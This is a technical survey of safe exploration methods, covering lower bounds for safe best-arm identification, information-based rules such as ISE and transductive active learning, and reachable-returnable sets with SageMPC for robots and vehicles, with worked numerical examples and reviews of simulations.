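A lower bound is a number of measurements below which no algorithm can give reliable answers. An instance-dependent bound gives this number for each particular problem, and we would need that to know when a learner can skip part of the safe set.

The most complete results concern a simpler problem than safe exploration on a map. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) consider a trial of several drugs, each with a known safe starting dose and an unknown maximum safe dose. The learner must find the drug with the greatest effect at a safe dose while testing only safe doses. In their main model, effect and toxicity both rise in proportion to the dose.

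Let r be a drug's effect per unit of toxicity, so that its greatest safe effect is c·r, where c is the toxicity limit. The gap Δ is the difference between the greatest safe effects of the best drug and of the drug in question. If the noise has variance 1 and the learner may name the wrong drug with probability at most δ, it needs on average at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + r*² + r²) / Δ²

measurements, where r* belongs to the best drug and the sum runs over all the others. The 1 in the numerator is the cost of comparing effects. The terms with r* and r are the cost of finding out where the safety limits lie.

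The learner has to locate a close rival's safety limit fairly precisely but needs only a rough estimate for a poor drug. In one of the paper's simulated problems, c = 1, the best drug has r = 1, one rival has r = 0.6, and all the rest have r = 0.2. The close rival adds about 14.8 to the sum, while each poor drug adds only 3.2. With ten drugs and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 57 measurements.

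Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this lower bound. It raises the doses in rounds and drops a drug as soon as the most it could safely achieve is below what another drug is sure to achieve, so it can drop a poor drug long before finding its maximum safe dose. The lower bound holds even for a learner that may use every safe dose from the start, so working up from low doses adds only lower-order terms, though these can be large if the starting doses are very low.

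The saving disappears if we assume less about the drugs. In a second model, effect and toxicity rise with the dose but not necessarily in proportion, and the effect may rise suddenly. A drug that has done nothing so far could then start working just below its safety limit. Wang and colleagues point out that testing only safe doses can't rule this out, so they let the learner go slightly over the limit. Their algorithm drops a drug only after testing a dose beyond the limit, so it has to explore the whole safe range of every drug it rejects. In simulations with 3 to 20 drugs, it still needed only about half as many tests as SafeOpt, which they had to give a stopping rule.

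Learners that are allowed to test unsafe options can leave the safety of more options undetermined. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the final choice is safe. Its lower bound on samples includes those needed to show that the winner is safe and, for each rival, those needed to show either that it is unsafe or that it is worse, whichever takes fewer.

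Suppose the winner is safe by a margin of 0.5. Option 2 is almost as good but violates the limit by 0.5, and option 3 violates it by only 0.05 but is worse than the winner by 0.5. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² measurements. A learner that shows the winner to be safe, option 2 to be unsafe and option 3 to be worse therefore needs about 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 measurements. A learner that first settles the safety of all three needs about 4 + 4 + 400 = 408, nearly all of them on option 3, which would not be chosen even if it were safe.

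In Camilleri and colleagues' simulations, the difference was much smaller. With 100 options, their algorithm needed about half as many measurements as a method that first determined which options were safe. They also found that the algorithm doesn't reach the lower bound on every problem, and they suspect that the bound is too low. They leave open the version of the problem in which every test must be safe.

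In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) studied that version for options whose value and safety both depend linearly on a few features. Their learner first tests weakened versions of the options, which are known to be safe, until its certified set includes the best safe option. This phase adds a term to the number of measurements. The term may be avoidable, because they prove only an upper bound and write that the lower bound with safety constraints "is not clear".

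The results for learners judged on their performance during learning are also only upper bounds for particular algorithms. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), the initial exploration phase gets longer as the best option gets closer to the safety limit. This is plausible, since the learner must estimate the limit precisely before it can certify such an option. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* analyses an algorithm that estimates the safe set first and optimises afterwards.

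For safe Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes, there seems to be no published lower bound on how much of the safe set a learner must certify on a given problem. Camilleri and colleagues note that the SafeOpt and StageOpt papers don't provide one. The results on drugs don't carry over directly, because each drug has its own safe starting dose and tests of one drug give no information about another. A learner can therefore drop a poor drug without losing access to a better one, but on a map a poor option may be the only way to reach the best one. A lower bound for maps would also have to account for what each option might lead to.

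## Can a measure of information choose what to test?

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE choose from different sets of certified options, but all three measure the candidate with the greatest width. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* keeps this rule, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* still builds SafeOpt's sets of expanders and potential maximisers.

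Bottero and colleagues object that uncertainty at a certified option is only a "proxy objective", because the goal is to find out whether options the learner may not try yet are safe. A certified option can be very uncertain because it is barely related to any other option, and measuring it then reveals almost nothing about the others. SafeOpt and StageOpt reduce the problem by measuring only expanders and potential maximisers, but they need the Lipschitz constant L to find the expanders.

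*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* shows the effect of a wrong L with the constraint q(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05. This function rises steeply to the left and flattens out just above zero to the right, so a good learner would soon finish with the left side and concentrate on the right-hand edge of the safe set. If L is too low, StageOpt treats almost every option as an expander and wastes measurements on the left. If L is too high, StageOpt runs out of expanders as soon as q gets close to zero, and the safe set stops growing.

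### How much a measurement reveals about safety

Bottero and colleagues propose Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), a rule that doesn't use L. It picks the certified option whose measurement should reveal the most about whether some option is safe.

Suppose the model gives option z a probability p of being unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

H(z) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

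H(z) is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. A measurement at x changes p, and the mutual information I(x; z) is the average drop in H(z) over all the readings possible at x under the model. ISE looks for the pair (x, z) with the largest I(x; z), then measures x. The option x must be certified, but z can be any option in the domain.

The average has no simple exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues use the close approximation H(z) ≈ exp(−0.46·m²), where m = μ(z)/σ(z) is the number of standard deviations between the estimate and the safety limit. The average entropy left after measuring x is then

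√((1 − r)/(1 − 0.08r)) · exp(−0.46·m²/(1 − 0.08r)), with r = ρ²·σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + s²).

Here ρ is the correlation between q(x) and q(z) under the current model, s² is the noise variance, and r is the share of the variance at z that the measurement would remove. The uncertainty at x matters because r is small when σ(x) is small compared with the noise. But r also depends on ρ², which a rule based on width ignores.

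For example, suppose an uncertified option z has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The noise variance is 0.01, and the learner can measure either of two certified options.

| Certified option | Standard deviation | Correlation with z | Variance removed at z | Information about z's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from z | 1.0 | 0.3 | 9% | 0.04 bits |
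| Near z | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% | 0.36 bits |

If both options count as expanders, StageOpt measures the far one because it is twice as uncertain. Measuring the near one would, however, give almost nine times as much information about z.

ISE also counts the information that measuring the far option would give about that option's own safety. With β = 2, the value used in the 2022 experiments, the estimate at a certified option is normally at least two standard deviations above zero. That leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the option is safe, so ISE still measures the near option.

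The noise affects the choice too. If readings at the near option had a noise variance of 0.5, one reading would give only about 0.11 bits about z. StageOpt would still make the same choice because the widths would not change.

ISE also gives low priority to options that are almost certainly unsafe, without needing a separate check for them. If the estimate at z were three standard deviations below zero, even the most informative measurement could provide only about 0.016 bits about whether z is safe.

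### Why ISE eventually maps everything

The proof of completeness depends on letting z be any option, including x itself. At first the most informative pairs have z outside the safe set, where there may be a whole bit to gain. When measurements can reveal little more about those options, the rule turns to what is still uncertain inside the safe set. For a finite set of options, the argument runs as follows:

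1. A measurement at x reveals at most σ²(x)/s² bits about the safety of any option. The rule therefore can't keep choosing an option that it already knows well.
2. The rule could always measure the most uncertain certified option to learn about that option's own safety. Whatever it does choose is at least as informative as that.
3. The total information about q grows slowly, so while the safe set stays the same, the measurements must become less and less informative. By step 2, the greatest uncertainty in the safe set then has to fall as well.
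4. Once β·σ(x) is at most ε throughout the safe set, either the set grows or it already contains everything reachable. It can grow only a finite number of times.

The 2022 paper proved only that the uncertainty vanishes if the safe set stops growing. Bottero and colleagues added the last step of the proof in 2024, which required a definition of "reachable" that doesn't use L. They count an option as reachable in one step if it would be certified by every model whose confidence bounds are valid and determine q to within ε on the current safe set.

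ISE's bound on running time is extremely weak. If a certified option has an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 10⁻²⁰ bits remain to be learned about its safety. It is sensible for ISE to skip such an option unless measuring it reveals something about others, but the proof can bound the option's uncertainty only once no more informative measurement is left. With β = 3 and a noise variance of 0.01, the proof guarantees a standard deviation of 0.1 across an unchanging safe set only after more than 10⁷⁰⁰ measurements. The comparable bound for methods that measure only options with wide confidence intervals is about 15,600.

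There may not even be a finite bound if β grows with the data, as Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula requires. Bottero and colleagues support a finite bound in that case with a plotted example, but the information guaranteed in step 2 appears to shrink faster than 1/n after n measurements. The proof's condition may therefore never be met, though none of this affects safety.

### Adding the search for the best option

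ISE explores the safe set without looking for a good option in it. The combined method, ISE-BO, adds a second quantity from max-value entropy search, an existing optimisation rule. This quantity is the information that a measurement at x would give about the highest value of f within the safe set. In each round, ISE-BO calculates both quantities for every certified option and measures the option with the largest single value of either.

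Both scores are amounts of information, so comparing them avoids comparing quantities in different units, such as degrees and newtons. Bottero and colleagues still say that the comparison works best when f and q have the same scale. They prove that, with a simplified version of the second score, the learner certifies the best reachable option and then learns its value to any chosen precision.

ISE-BO is only partly goal-directed. It can start optimising before it has learned the whole reachable set, which Bottero and colleagues point out is often unnecessary for finding the best option. But the first score does not depend on f. Suppose one measurement would give 0.3 bits about the safety of an option that is certainly worse than the best one found so far, and another would give 0.2 bits about the best value. ISE-BO takes the first. *Transductive Active Learning* therefore describes ISE-BO's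 expansion as "undirected", like SafeOpt's.

### Where ISE helps

The first experiments compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage on 100 functions drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian process, with 100 measurements for each. ISE certified more of the domain than StageOpt did with any tested value of L. It did about as well as a heuristic version of StageOpt that uses the model's confidence bounds, instead of L, to find expanders. The heuristic still measures the widest expander, so most of ISE's advantage in this test seems to come from not using L. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with three controller settings, ISE and StageOpt were about equally efficient.

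The 2024 experiments with ISE-BO had similar results. Bottero and colleagues drew 50 random problems on a square and allowed 100 measurements for each. ISE-BO and SafeOpt did about equally well, whether f and q were the same function or independent. Max-value entropy search restricted to certified options matched them when f and q were the same, because the edge of the safe set was often a promising place to look for the best option, but it did very badly when f and q were independent. Without the restriction, the same search broke the safety limit several hundred times as often as ISE-BO. ISE-BO and SafeOpt also did about equally well at tuning two settings of a simulated rotary pendulum.

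ISE-BO did better on a problem with a narrow safety margin. The value at the left end of the range was about 11, and the best value, about 18, lay far to the right. To get there, the learner had to cross a stretch where the value fell to about 0.7, close to the safety limit of 0. ISE-BO learned the left side first and then moved across. SafeOpt took longer when L was too high or too low, and the search restricted to certified options spent most of its time on the left.

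ISE-BO had its clearest advantage when the noise was uneven. Bottero and colleagues tested it on functions of four and six variables with two equally good optima, one on each side of the seed, and made the noise variance ten times greater on one side. SafeOpt-like methods sampled both sides about equally often and stayed close to the seed. ISE-BO took the noise into account and found better options with the same number of measurements, over 30 runs in each case. ISE had a similar advantage over StageOpt in nine and ten dimensions.

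ISE is harder to compute than it looks, because it searches over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables. In the problems with many variables, it therefore searched along one randomly chosen line at a time. But ISE doesn't need a grid of options. SafeOpt does, which makes it hard to apply to more than about three settings.

### Choosing the targets

ISE would be goal-directed if z had to be an option that matters for the goal. *Transductive Active Learning* develops this idea in a more general form. The learner has a set of targets, where it wants to know a function, and a set of permitted options, where it can measure. The two sets may overlap or be completely separate. The paper studies two rules:

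- **ITL** (information-based transductive learning) takes the measurement that gives the most information about the function's values at all the targets together.
- **VTL** (variance-based transductive learning) takes the measurement that leaves the smallest total variance at the targets.

In the earlier example with z as the only target, both rules measure the near option, which removes 62% of the variance at z.

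If the noise is the same everywhere and all the permitted options are also targets, ITL reduces to measuring the most uncertain option. Measuring the most uncertain option is therefore a good way to learn about options that the learner may already try. It becomes a proxy for learning about the targets only when they lie outside the permitted options.

The paper writes η²(x) for the irreducible uncertainty at target x, the variance that would remain even if the learner knew the function exactly at every permitted option. For both rules, the variance at a target after n measurements is at most

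σ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C·γ_A(n)/√n,

where C is a constant and γ_A(n) is the most that n permitted measurements can reveal about the targets. For a target that the learner is allowed to measure, η²(x) is zero and the bound improves to C′·γ_A(n)/n. If γ_A stays about constant, a tenfold reduction in the second term takes 100 times as many measurements for a target outside the permitted set, but only ten times as many for one inside it.

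For ITL, the slower rate comes from a short argument:

1. If measurements give diminishing returns, the best one available after n rounds can give at most about γ_A(n)/n units of information about the targets.
2. For any target, there is a group of at most about √n measurements that would together remove nearly all of its removable uncertainty.
3. With diminishing returns, the whole group can give at most √n times as much as the best single measurement, which is about γ_A(n)/√n.

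A small set of targets can make γ_A much smaller than the ordinary information capacity γ. In the earlier example, the goal has a correlation of 0.8 with option A and 0.5 with option B, which is unrelated to A. However often the learner measures A and B, it can get at most about 1.6 bits about the value at the goal. With a noise variance of 0.01, 100 readings can give about 12 bits about A and B, most of which is irrelevant to the goal.

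### When measurements are worth more together

The same example violates the assumption of diminishing returns. With exact measurements, B gives 0.21 bits about the goal on its own but 0.86 bits once the learner knows A. Part of the information from B is useful only when the learner can separate it from A's contribution.

This does no harm here, because A is informative enough for the learner to measure it first and then go on to B. In other problems, a rule that looks only one measurement ahead can fail completely. Suppose the learner wants to know whether two fair coins landed on different sides. Seeing one coin gives no information about this, so the rule assigns no value to looking at either, even though seeing both would settle the question. In a Gaussian model, an informative pair of measurements always contains at least one that is informative on its own, but that measurement may provide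 an arbitrarily small share of the pair's information.

For ITL with a Gaussian process, the assumption always holds when every permitted option is also a target. In goal-directed safe exploration, the learner is not allowed to try many of the targets, so the assumption can fail. The paper extends its analysis to such cases with a factor that grows when later measurements are more informative than earlier ones. The learner can calculate this factor as it takes measurements.

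The constant C can also be very large. In the proof for outside targets, it is proportional to the number of permitted options divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix. If two neighbouring options have a correlation of 0.99, dividing by that eigenvalue multiplies C by at least 100, and the factor is much larger for a smooth function on a fine grid. The rates show which quantities matter, but they are a poor guide to how many measurements a real problem needs.

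### Targets that safe measurements can't settle

Any learner that relies only on the model has to accept η. In the example with A and B, η is 0.33 at the goal. The paper's definition of reachability takes this into account. An uncertified option x is reachable from the current safe set only if

q(x) ≥ β·(η(x) + ε).

With β = 3, the goal must therefore have a value of about 1 or more, even before allowing for ε. With β = 4.7, as in the first section's example, the goal needs a value of about 1.6. A goal with a true value of 0.5 is safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever certify it.

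This benchmark also depends on β, which grows with the number of measurements, so a learner that needs more measurements may have to meet a less demanding standard. Sui and colleagues' reachable safe set depends only on the problem and the tolerance, so it stays the same however many measurements a learner needs.

ITL and VTL choose measurements by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the targets. For any one target, this reduction approaches zero once only η is left, so the learner turns to targets it can still learn about, even if the first is still uncertain. That first target may stay undecided forever. GoOSE drops a goal that it can't certify from its current safe set, but ITL and VTL drop a target for safety reasons only when the upper limit on q falls below zero, which may never happen if η is large.

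### What this guarantees in safe optimisation

In safe optimisation, the permitted options are the certified ones. The targets are all the options that might be both safe and the best, meaning their upper limit on q is at least 0 and their upper limit on f is at least the highest lower limit on f among the certified options. Both sets change as the learner gathers data.

This one set of targets covers both optimising and expanding. A certified option is a target if it could be the best, and an uncertified one is a target if it could be both safe and better than anything found so far. In the example of four options in a row, C was a poor option adjacent to the uncertified option D. If D could be safe and valuable under the model, it is a target, so the learner has a reason to measure C. The learner stops working towards D as soon as new readings show that it can't be the best, a check that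 GoOSE doesn't make.

The theorem guarantees safety at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. It also guarantees that the learner eventually finds an option within ε of the best one in the reachable safe set, provided that the removable uncertainty shrinks to zero. The completeness guarantee covers only the targets, so to certify the whole reachable safe set, the learner has to target every option that might be safe but isn't yet certified. It can therefore switch from goal-directed exploration to full expansion just by changing its list of targets.

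As with GoOSE, the worst-case bound on running time is no better than for full expansion. It is still the time needed for one enlargement multiplied by one more than the number of safe options, including those that can't be reached.

### Tests of the two rules

*Transductive Active Learning* tested ITL and VTL on three simulated safe-optimisation problems:

- On a line of 500 options, the main difficulty was to enlarge the safe set far enough to reach the best one.
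- On a grid of 2,500 points representing an island, the learner looked for the best view of a coral reef to the north-east without leaving the island.
- A quadcopter had to fly to a given position and hover there while staying at least half a metre above the ground. The learner tuned four controller settings, one for each rotor.

The baselines included ISE, SafeOpt with either the true Lipschitz constant or an estimate, and a heuristic SafeOpt that doesn't use the constant. Each method had 10 runs on each of the first two problems and 25 on the quadcopter. ITL and VTL did at least as well as these methods on all three problems, and VTL was usually slightly ahead of ITL. The heuristic SafeOpt failed on the line because it didn't enlarge the safe set enough. ISE had trouble on the island, where it kept expanding the safe set without balancing this against the search for a better view. ISE-BO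 also did poorly on the line and somewhat worse than ITL and VTL on the island.

On the quadcopter, ITL and VTL never broke the height limit. A standard method that only favours options it predicts to be safe broke it in an average of 1.6 of the first 50 trials. These tests used a fixed β of 10, which is much more cautious than the 2 or 3 used in most of the earlier experiments.

SafeOpt did worse than the two rules on the quadcopter and the line even when it had the true L, so a badly chosen constant doesn't fully explain its worse results. But SafeOpt also certifies options differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing measurements by information. Neither group tested its method on a physical machine.

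An experiment without a safety constraint gives cleaner evidence that specifying targets reduces the number of measurements needed. The paper used ITL and VTL to choose training images for neural networks that had to recognise only some of the classes in a large collection, such as the digits 3, 6 and 9. The targets were unlabelled images of those classes, and the rules could choose from labelled images of every class. Both rules led to more accurate networks than random selection and the other selection methods. ITL picked images from the wanted classes more than twice as often as a method that chose the images most similar to the targets.

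In the last safe-exploration test, the constraint had three safe peaks separated by unsafe valleys, and only two of the peaks were known at the start. SafeOpt never found the third in 100 measurements, but ITL did. When the Lipschitz rule uses a known safe option to certify another, it also certifies every option on the straight line between them, so it can never certify a peak across an unsafe valley. A model whose kernel captures the repeating pattern can infer from one peak that another is safe. But if the kernel is wrong, for example because the real pattern stops after the second peak, the same inference could certify an unsafe option.

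## Does the argument carry over to moving machines?

The argument carries over to most vehicles and robots, provided the learner knows exactly how the machine responds to its controls. Prajapat and colleagues prove this for machines that move through continuous space and have to find out where it is safe to go. Such a machine can't jump to a measurement point, so it may go only to places it can return from. The proof of completeness also has to change, because adding options one at a time doesn't work when there are infinitely many.

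SafeMDP and GoOSE also require a way back, but they treat the world as a finite network of places joined by simple moves, such as one step to the left. A vehicle's state includes its speed and heading as well as its position. With 100 grid values each for two position coordinates, speed, heading and rate of turn, the network would have 10 billion nodes. The learner would have to update its safe sets over all of them after each measurement.

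### Reachable-returnable sets

A state is a full description of the machine at one moment. For a cart on a rail, it consists of the position and the speed. Suppose the rail is safe up to the 16-metre mark, and the cart can speed up or slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. At 4 metres per second, it needs 4 metres to stop. If it passes the 13-metre mark at this speed, it is still on safe track, but it will reach the 17-metre mark even if it brakes as hard as it can.

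Prajapat and colleagues rule out such states with the reachable-returnable set. The definition starts from a base, a set of states in which the machine can stay safely for as long as it likes. For a base X, a set S of permitted states and a time limit T,

R_T(X, S) is the set of all states z for which some control signal takes the machine from X through z and back to X within time T, without leaving S.

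If S is the pessimistic safe set, this gives the states the learner may visit, and if S is the optimistic safe set, it gives the states that might still turn out to be visitable. The basic version of the method doesn't use the Lipschitz constant L. A state x is in the pessimistic set when l(x) ≥ 0 and in the optimistic set when u(x) − ε ≥ 0.

The base replaces the seed set. It can be a single point where the machine can stand still, and it may grow but never shrink. The machine must also be able to get from any state in the base to any other within time T_c, passing only through certified states.

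A larger base can save a lot of travel. Suppose the cart stands at position 10, T is 5 seconds, and the learner has certified everything up to position 16. If the base is position 10 alone, the cart can go only 3.1 metres before it has to turn round. If the base includes every certified position where the cart can stand still, the cart only has to stop at the far end, and it can reach position 16 in 3.5 seconds.

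### Why exploration still finishes

The limit on the number of measurements carries over directly, because it holds for any learner that measures only where the width is at least ε. Eventually, every state the learner can visit has a width below ε. Prajapat and colleagues prove that by then the pessimistic reachable-returnable set contains the optimistic one, so the learner has no more states to discover.

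Suppose instead that some state x is in the optimistic reachable-returnable set but not in the pessimistic one. Then a route leads from the base through x and back without leaving the optimistic safe set. The route starts among states the learner may visit and later leaves them, so it crosses the edge of this region at some state b. The lower limit at b is 0 because b is on the edge of what the learner has certified, and the upper limit is at least ε because b is in the optimistic safe set. The width at b is therefore at least ε. But the learner can visit b, and no state it can visit has a width that large, so no such x exists.

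This argument depends only on the widths at the edge, so even full exploration can leave much of the interior unmeasured, as in the 32-measurement run on the track.

### A pendulum that cannot turn back

The proof assumes that the learner can reach the edge of the certified region and come back. Prajapat and colleagues give an example where this is impossible, a pendulum that can rotate only counter-clockwise. It starts at a safe angle with an unknown hazard somewhere ahead. To learn more about the hazard, the learner has to move the pendulum toward the edge of the certified angles. By the time the pendulum is close enough for the learner to detect the hazard, a collision is unavoidable.

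The pendulum can't go back the way it came, and the only other way to its starting point leads through the hazard. The region it may visit therefore ends well inside the certified region, at angles where the lower limit is still above 0, so the proof fails at the step that needs a lower limit of exactly 0. The learner stays safe, but neither it nor any other method that has to stay safe can guarantee full exploration.

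The theorem excludes such machines by an assumption about edges. Every point on the edge of the pessimistic reachable-returnable set must lie in at least one of two places:

- on the edge of the pessimistic safe set
- on the edge of what the machine could visit and return from if there were no unknown hazards at all

The second case allows for limits that the learner knows in advance, such as how far the machine can travel in time T.

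Machines satisfy the assumption if they are locally controllable, meaning that slight adjustments to the controls can take them to any state close to their planned path. Prajapat and colleagues say these include cars, wheeled robots and drones. Their proof does not include limits on the control inputs, but they show that a designer can add them by treating the current input as part of the state. A separate technical assumption excludes oddly shaped regions, such as two areas that touch at a single point.

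### Heading for a goal

To reach a goal, Prajapat and colleagues apply the stopping rule described earlier to the reachable-returnable sets. The optimistic goal is the place with the lowest loss in the optimistic set, and the pessimistic goal is its counterpart in the pessimistic set. The machine stops at the pessimistic goal once the loss there is no higher than at the optimistic goal. Until then, it looks at the places it may visit where the width is at least ε, measures at the one nearest the optimistic goal, and returns to the base before repeating the process.

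Both goals must be places where the machine can come to rest. The designer can define "nearest" as, for example, straight-line distance, travel time, or a mixture of distance and loss.

The loss function replaces GoOSE's oracle. If the destination turns out to be out of reach, the next-best place automatically becomes the optimistic goal, so the learner doesn't need a new proposal. Suppose the cart's destination is position 18 on the track and the loss is the distance from there. As in the earlier run, the learner uses L to rule out everything beyond position 16 after 16 measurements. Position 16 is then both the optimistic and the pessimistic goal, so the cart stops there, 2 metres short of its destination. The learner has not explored the track to the left of position 8, and nothing there could be closer to 18 than position 16 is.

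### The average-regret bound

Regret at a given moment is the difference between the loss where the machine is and the lowest loss it could safely have reached, up to the tolerance ε. The proof that its average over a time τ shrinks in proportion to 1/τ is short. Let D be the largest possible difference between two losses. While the machine explores, its regret is at most D. Exploration takes at most n*·(T + T_c), where n* is the maximum number of measurements. After that, the machine rests at a place at least as good as the best one in the benchmark, so it adds no further regret. Therefore

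average regret ≤ D·n*·(T + T_c) / τ.

The bound is useful only after a long time. Suppose D is 20 metres, each measuring trip takes at most 10 seconds, and n* is the 15,600 from the earlier example. For the first 43 hours the bound is above 20 metres, so it gives no information. It falls to 1 metre after 36 days. If the learner stopped exploring after 100 measurements, the average would fall to 1 metre in less than six hours.

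The 1/τ rate also doesn't show that heading for the goal helps, because a learner that explored everything first would satisfy the same bound.

### SageMPC: replanning on the way

Returning to the base after every measurement wastes time, especially if the next measurement is close to the last one. SageMPC avoids this with model predictive control (MPC), a standard technique in which a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first part and then plans again from the machine's new position. Each SageMPC plan must reach a place worth measuring and end in the base, with every state along the way certified, so the learner always has a safe way back. After the measurement, it updates its bounds and plans again from its current position, so it rarely has to return to the base.

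This is safe because the rest of the old plan remains valid. The certified set only grows, so a route certified before the measurement is still certified afterwards. If the new plan is no better, the machine can follow the old one back to the base and stay there.

When SageMPC replans, the machine may be at a place from which it can't reach any state with a width of at least ε and still get back in time, even though such states exist elsewhere. SageMPC therefore treats the width condition as a preference when it plans from the current position. If the best plan doesn't meet the condition, the machine returns to the base, and the learner searches again from every possible starting point there, this time requiring the width condition. Prajapat and colleagues report that this fallback is rarely needed in practice. With it, SageMPC keeps the guarantees of the slower method.

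### The simulations

Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle robot in areas with randomly generated hazards. They compared three variants:

- **SageOC** returns to the base after each measurement.
- **SageMPC** replans from where it is.
- **SageMPC with L** also uses the Lipschitz constant to enlarge the certified set. It measures only at places that it has certified through their neighbours and whose own lower limit is not yet above 0.

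In the full-exploration experiments, each variant ran four times in each of 10 environments. All three variants explored everything they could safely reach and stayed safe. SageMPC finished sooner than SageOC, and the variant with L finished sooner still, partly because it could stop once the remaining uncertainty lay only in the interior.

The goal-seeking tests also used 10 environments, with random goals and four runs in each. Some goals could be unsafe, in which case the robot had to find the closest safe position. All three variants reached the best safe position, and they ranked in the same order by speed as before. Restricting where to measure helped less here, because a robot heading for a goal outside the certified region already measures mostly near the region's edge.

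These simulations don't follow the theory exactly. They set the limits at a fixed distance of about 1.7 standard deviations from the estimate, instead of using the much larger theoretical multiplier. They also used only the latest limits, while the theory keeps the tightest found so far. A new reading could therefore lower l(x) and remove a state from the certified set, in which case the argument that the old plan remains valid would fail. The variant with L used the true Lipschitz constant, which the designer of a real robot would not know.

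In a separate demonstration, SageMPC drove a simulated car, which can't turn on the spot and has to plan wide curves. The base included every certified position where the car could stand still, so the way back was simply to brake. This allowed plans of 25 steps, compared with 80 for the unicycle. The car faced three maps:

- On a map cluttered with obstacles, it found its way to the goal.
- On a map with one large obstacle, it had to explore almost the whole area before it got round to the goal on the other side.
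- On a map with an unreachable goal, it settled at the best safe place without exploring everything.

The car hit nothing on any of the maps. The planning software ran at most 20 iterations per plan, each taking 9.82 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor. The slowest plan took 258.7 milliseconds, on the map with the large obstacle, where the learner had collected 146 measurements. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 2.6 metres in that time.

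### Did heading for the goal save anything?

The simulations don't show how many measurements directed exploration saves, because Prajapat and colleagues never compared it with full exploration on the same task. They compared the three variants on full exploration and separately on goal-seeking, with different measures of success. To estimate the saving, they would have had to give a full explorer the same goals and count the measurements each method needed. The car maps suggest that the saving varies a great deal, since one map required almost full exploration and another did not.

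The closest comparison comes from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by largely the same group, which extends the approach to machines with unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, SageDynX, learns only what the task requires. The paper compares it with a two-stage method that explores first and then pursues the task, using simulations in which a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path and a car had to follow a racing line. Regret was the vehicle's distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have put it, added up over time. Over 10 runs of each task, SageDynX had about a tenth of the two-stage method's regret.

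This is good evidence against exploring first on a task that has already started, but it exaggerates the saving. The two-stage method explored for a fixed 500 steps on the drone and 1,000 on the car, rather than stopping when it had learned enough. Each path had 500 steps, so the drone explored for a full lap before working on its task, and the car for two. Much of the tenfold gap may come from these fixed lengths. A fairer test would end the first stage as soon as its stopping rule allowed.

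### Tuning a real racing car

The same rule for choosing measurements has also worked on hardware, in an easier setting. Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, used it to tune the controller of a 1:28-scale radio-controlled racing car. They adjusted the weights on the controller's competing objectives while requiring a minimum level of performance, such as a maximum lap time. An "unsafe" setting therefore made the car slow or stop.

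In a one-dimensional illustration of COAT-MPC, the goal was still outside the certified set at the fifth trial. The learner reached the goal by the 15th trial and found the best setting at the 28th. On the racing task, Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues report that COAT-MPC had fewer violations and lower total regret than the methods they compared it with.

Although the car moves, COAT-MPC needs no reachable-returnable set because the learner can switch to any other certified setting between laps. The experiment therefore supports the rule for choosing measurements but doesn't test whether a vehicle can explore unknown ground and return.

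### Computing time and the cost of exploring

SageMPC's slowest plan was on the map with the most data. This is a general problem with Gaussian processes, because the computation for each prediction grows with the number of readings, and a planner makes many predictions for each plan. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full model with a weighted sum of a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, so the computation depends on the number of waves instead of the number of readings.

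Faster approximations already existed, but according to Jagdt and colleagues none had error bounds that hold at all states at once, which the safety proofs need. Their bounds include an allowance for the waves left out of the approximation, which shrinks as more waves are kept. On a simulated pendulum, exploration with the simplified model worked about as well as with the full one, and computing time hardly changed as the initial data set grew. The simplified model is worth using only with large data sets. The planner in these tests was designed to reach uncertain states, not a goal, so the faster model still has to be combined with a rule like SageMPC's.

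A short planning time doesn't make exploration cheap for the task itself. SageMPC stops exploring when it can't gain anything more, but until then it sets no limit on the cost apart from the worst-case bound. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, give the operator a budget, the largest loss of performance that exploration may cause. Their method, Dual-gatekeeper, works as follows:

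1. It generates several exploratory manoeuvres, each with a backup plan for continuing the task.
2. It rejects any pair that fails a safety check.
3. It rejects any remaining pair whose predicted cost would exceed the budget.
4. It carries out the manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most. If none is left, it continues with its existing safe plan.

Naveed and colleagues apply this to a quadrotor with uncertain air drag and a racing car with uncertain tyre grip. A budget suits a mission with a deadline, where a guarantee that the machine will eventually find the best place is of little use. But the budget may run out just before exploration would have helped.

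### How much must the learner know about the machine?

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, object that guaranteed exploration of this kind requires exact knowledge of the dynamics, which engineers rarely have. This is a serious objection to SageMPC, because if the car's tyres grip less than the model predicts, a braking path planned to end inside the certified region may end outside it, however accurate the bounds on q are.

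Tonini and colleagues assume only a rough linear model that is good enough to stabilise the process, and they learn the difference between this model and reality as they go. They tested the method in simulation on a small mathematical system and on three connected water tanks. Their controller is supposed to seek informative measurements as well as stay safe, but as published, the term that rewards uncertainty depends only on the current state. It has the same value for every control input, so it can't affect which input the controller chooses.

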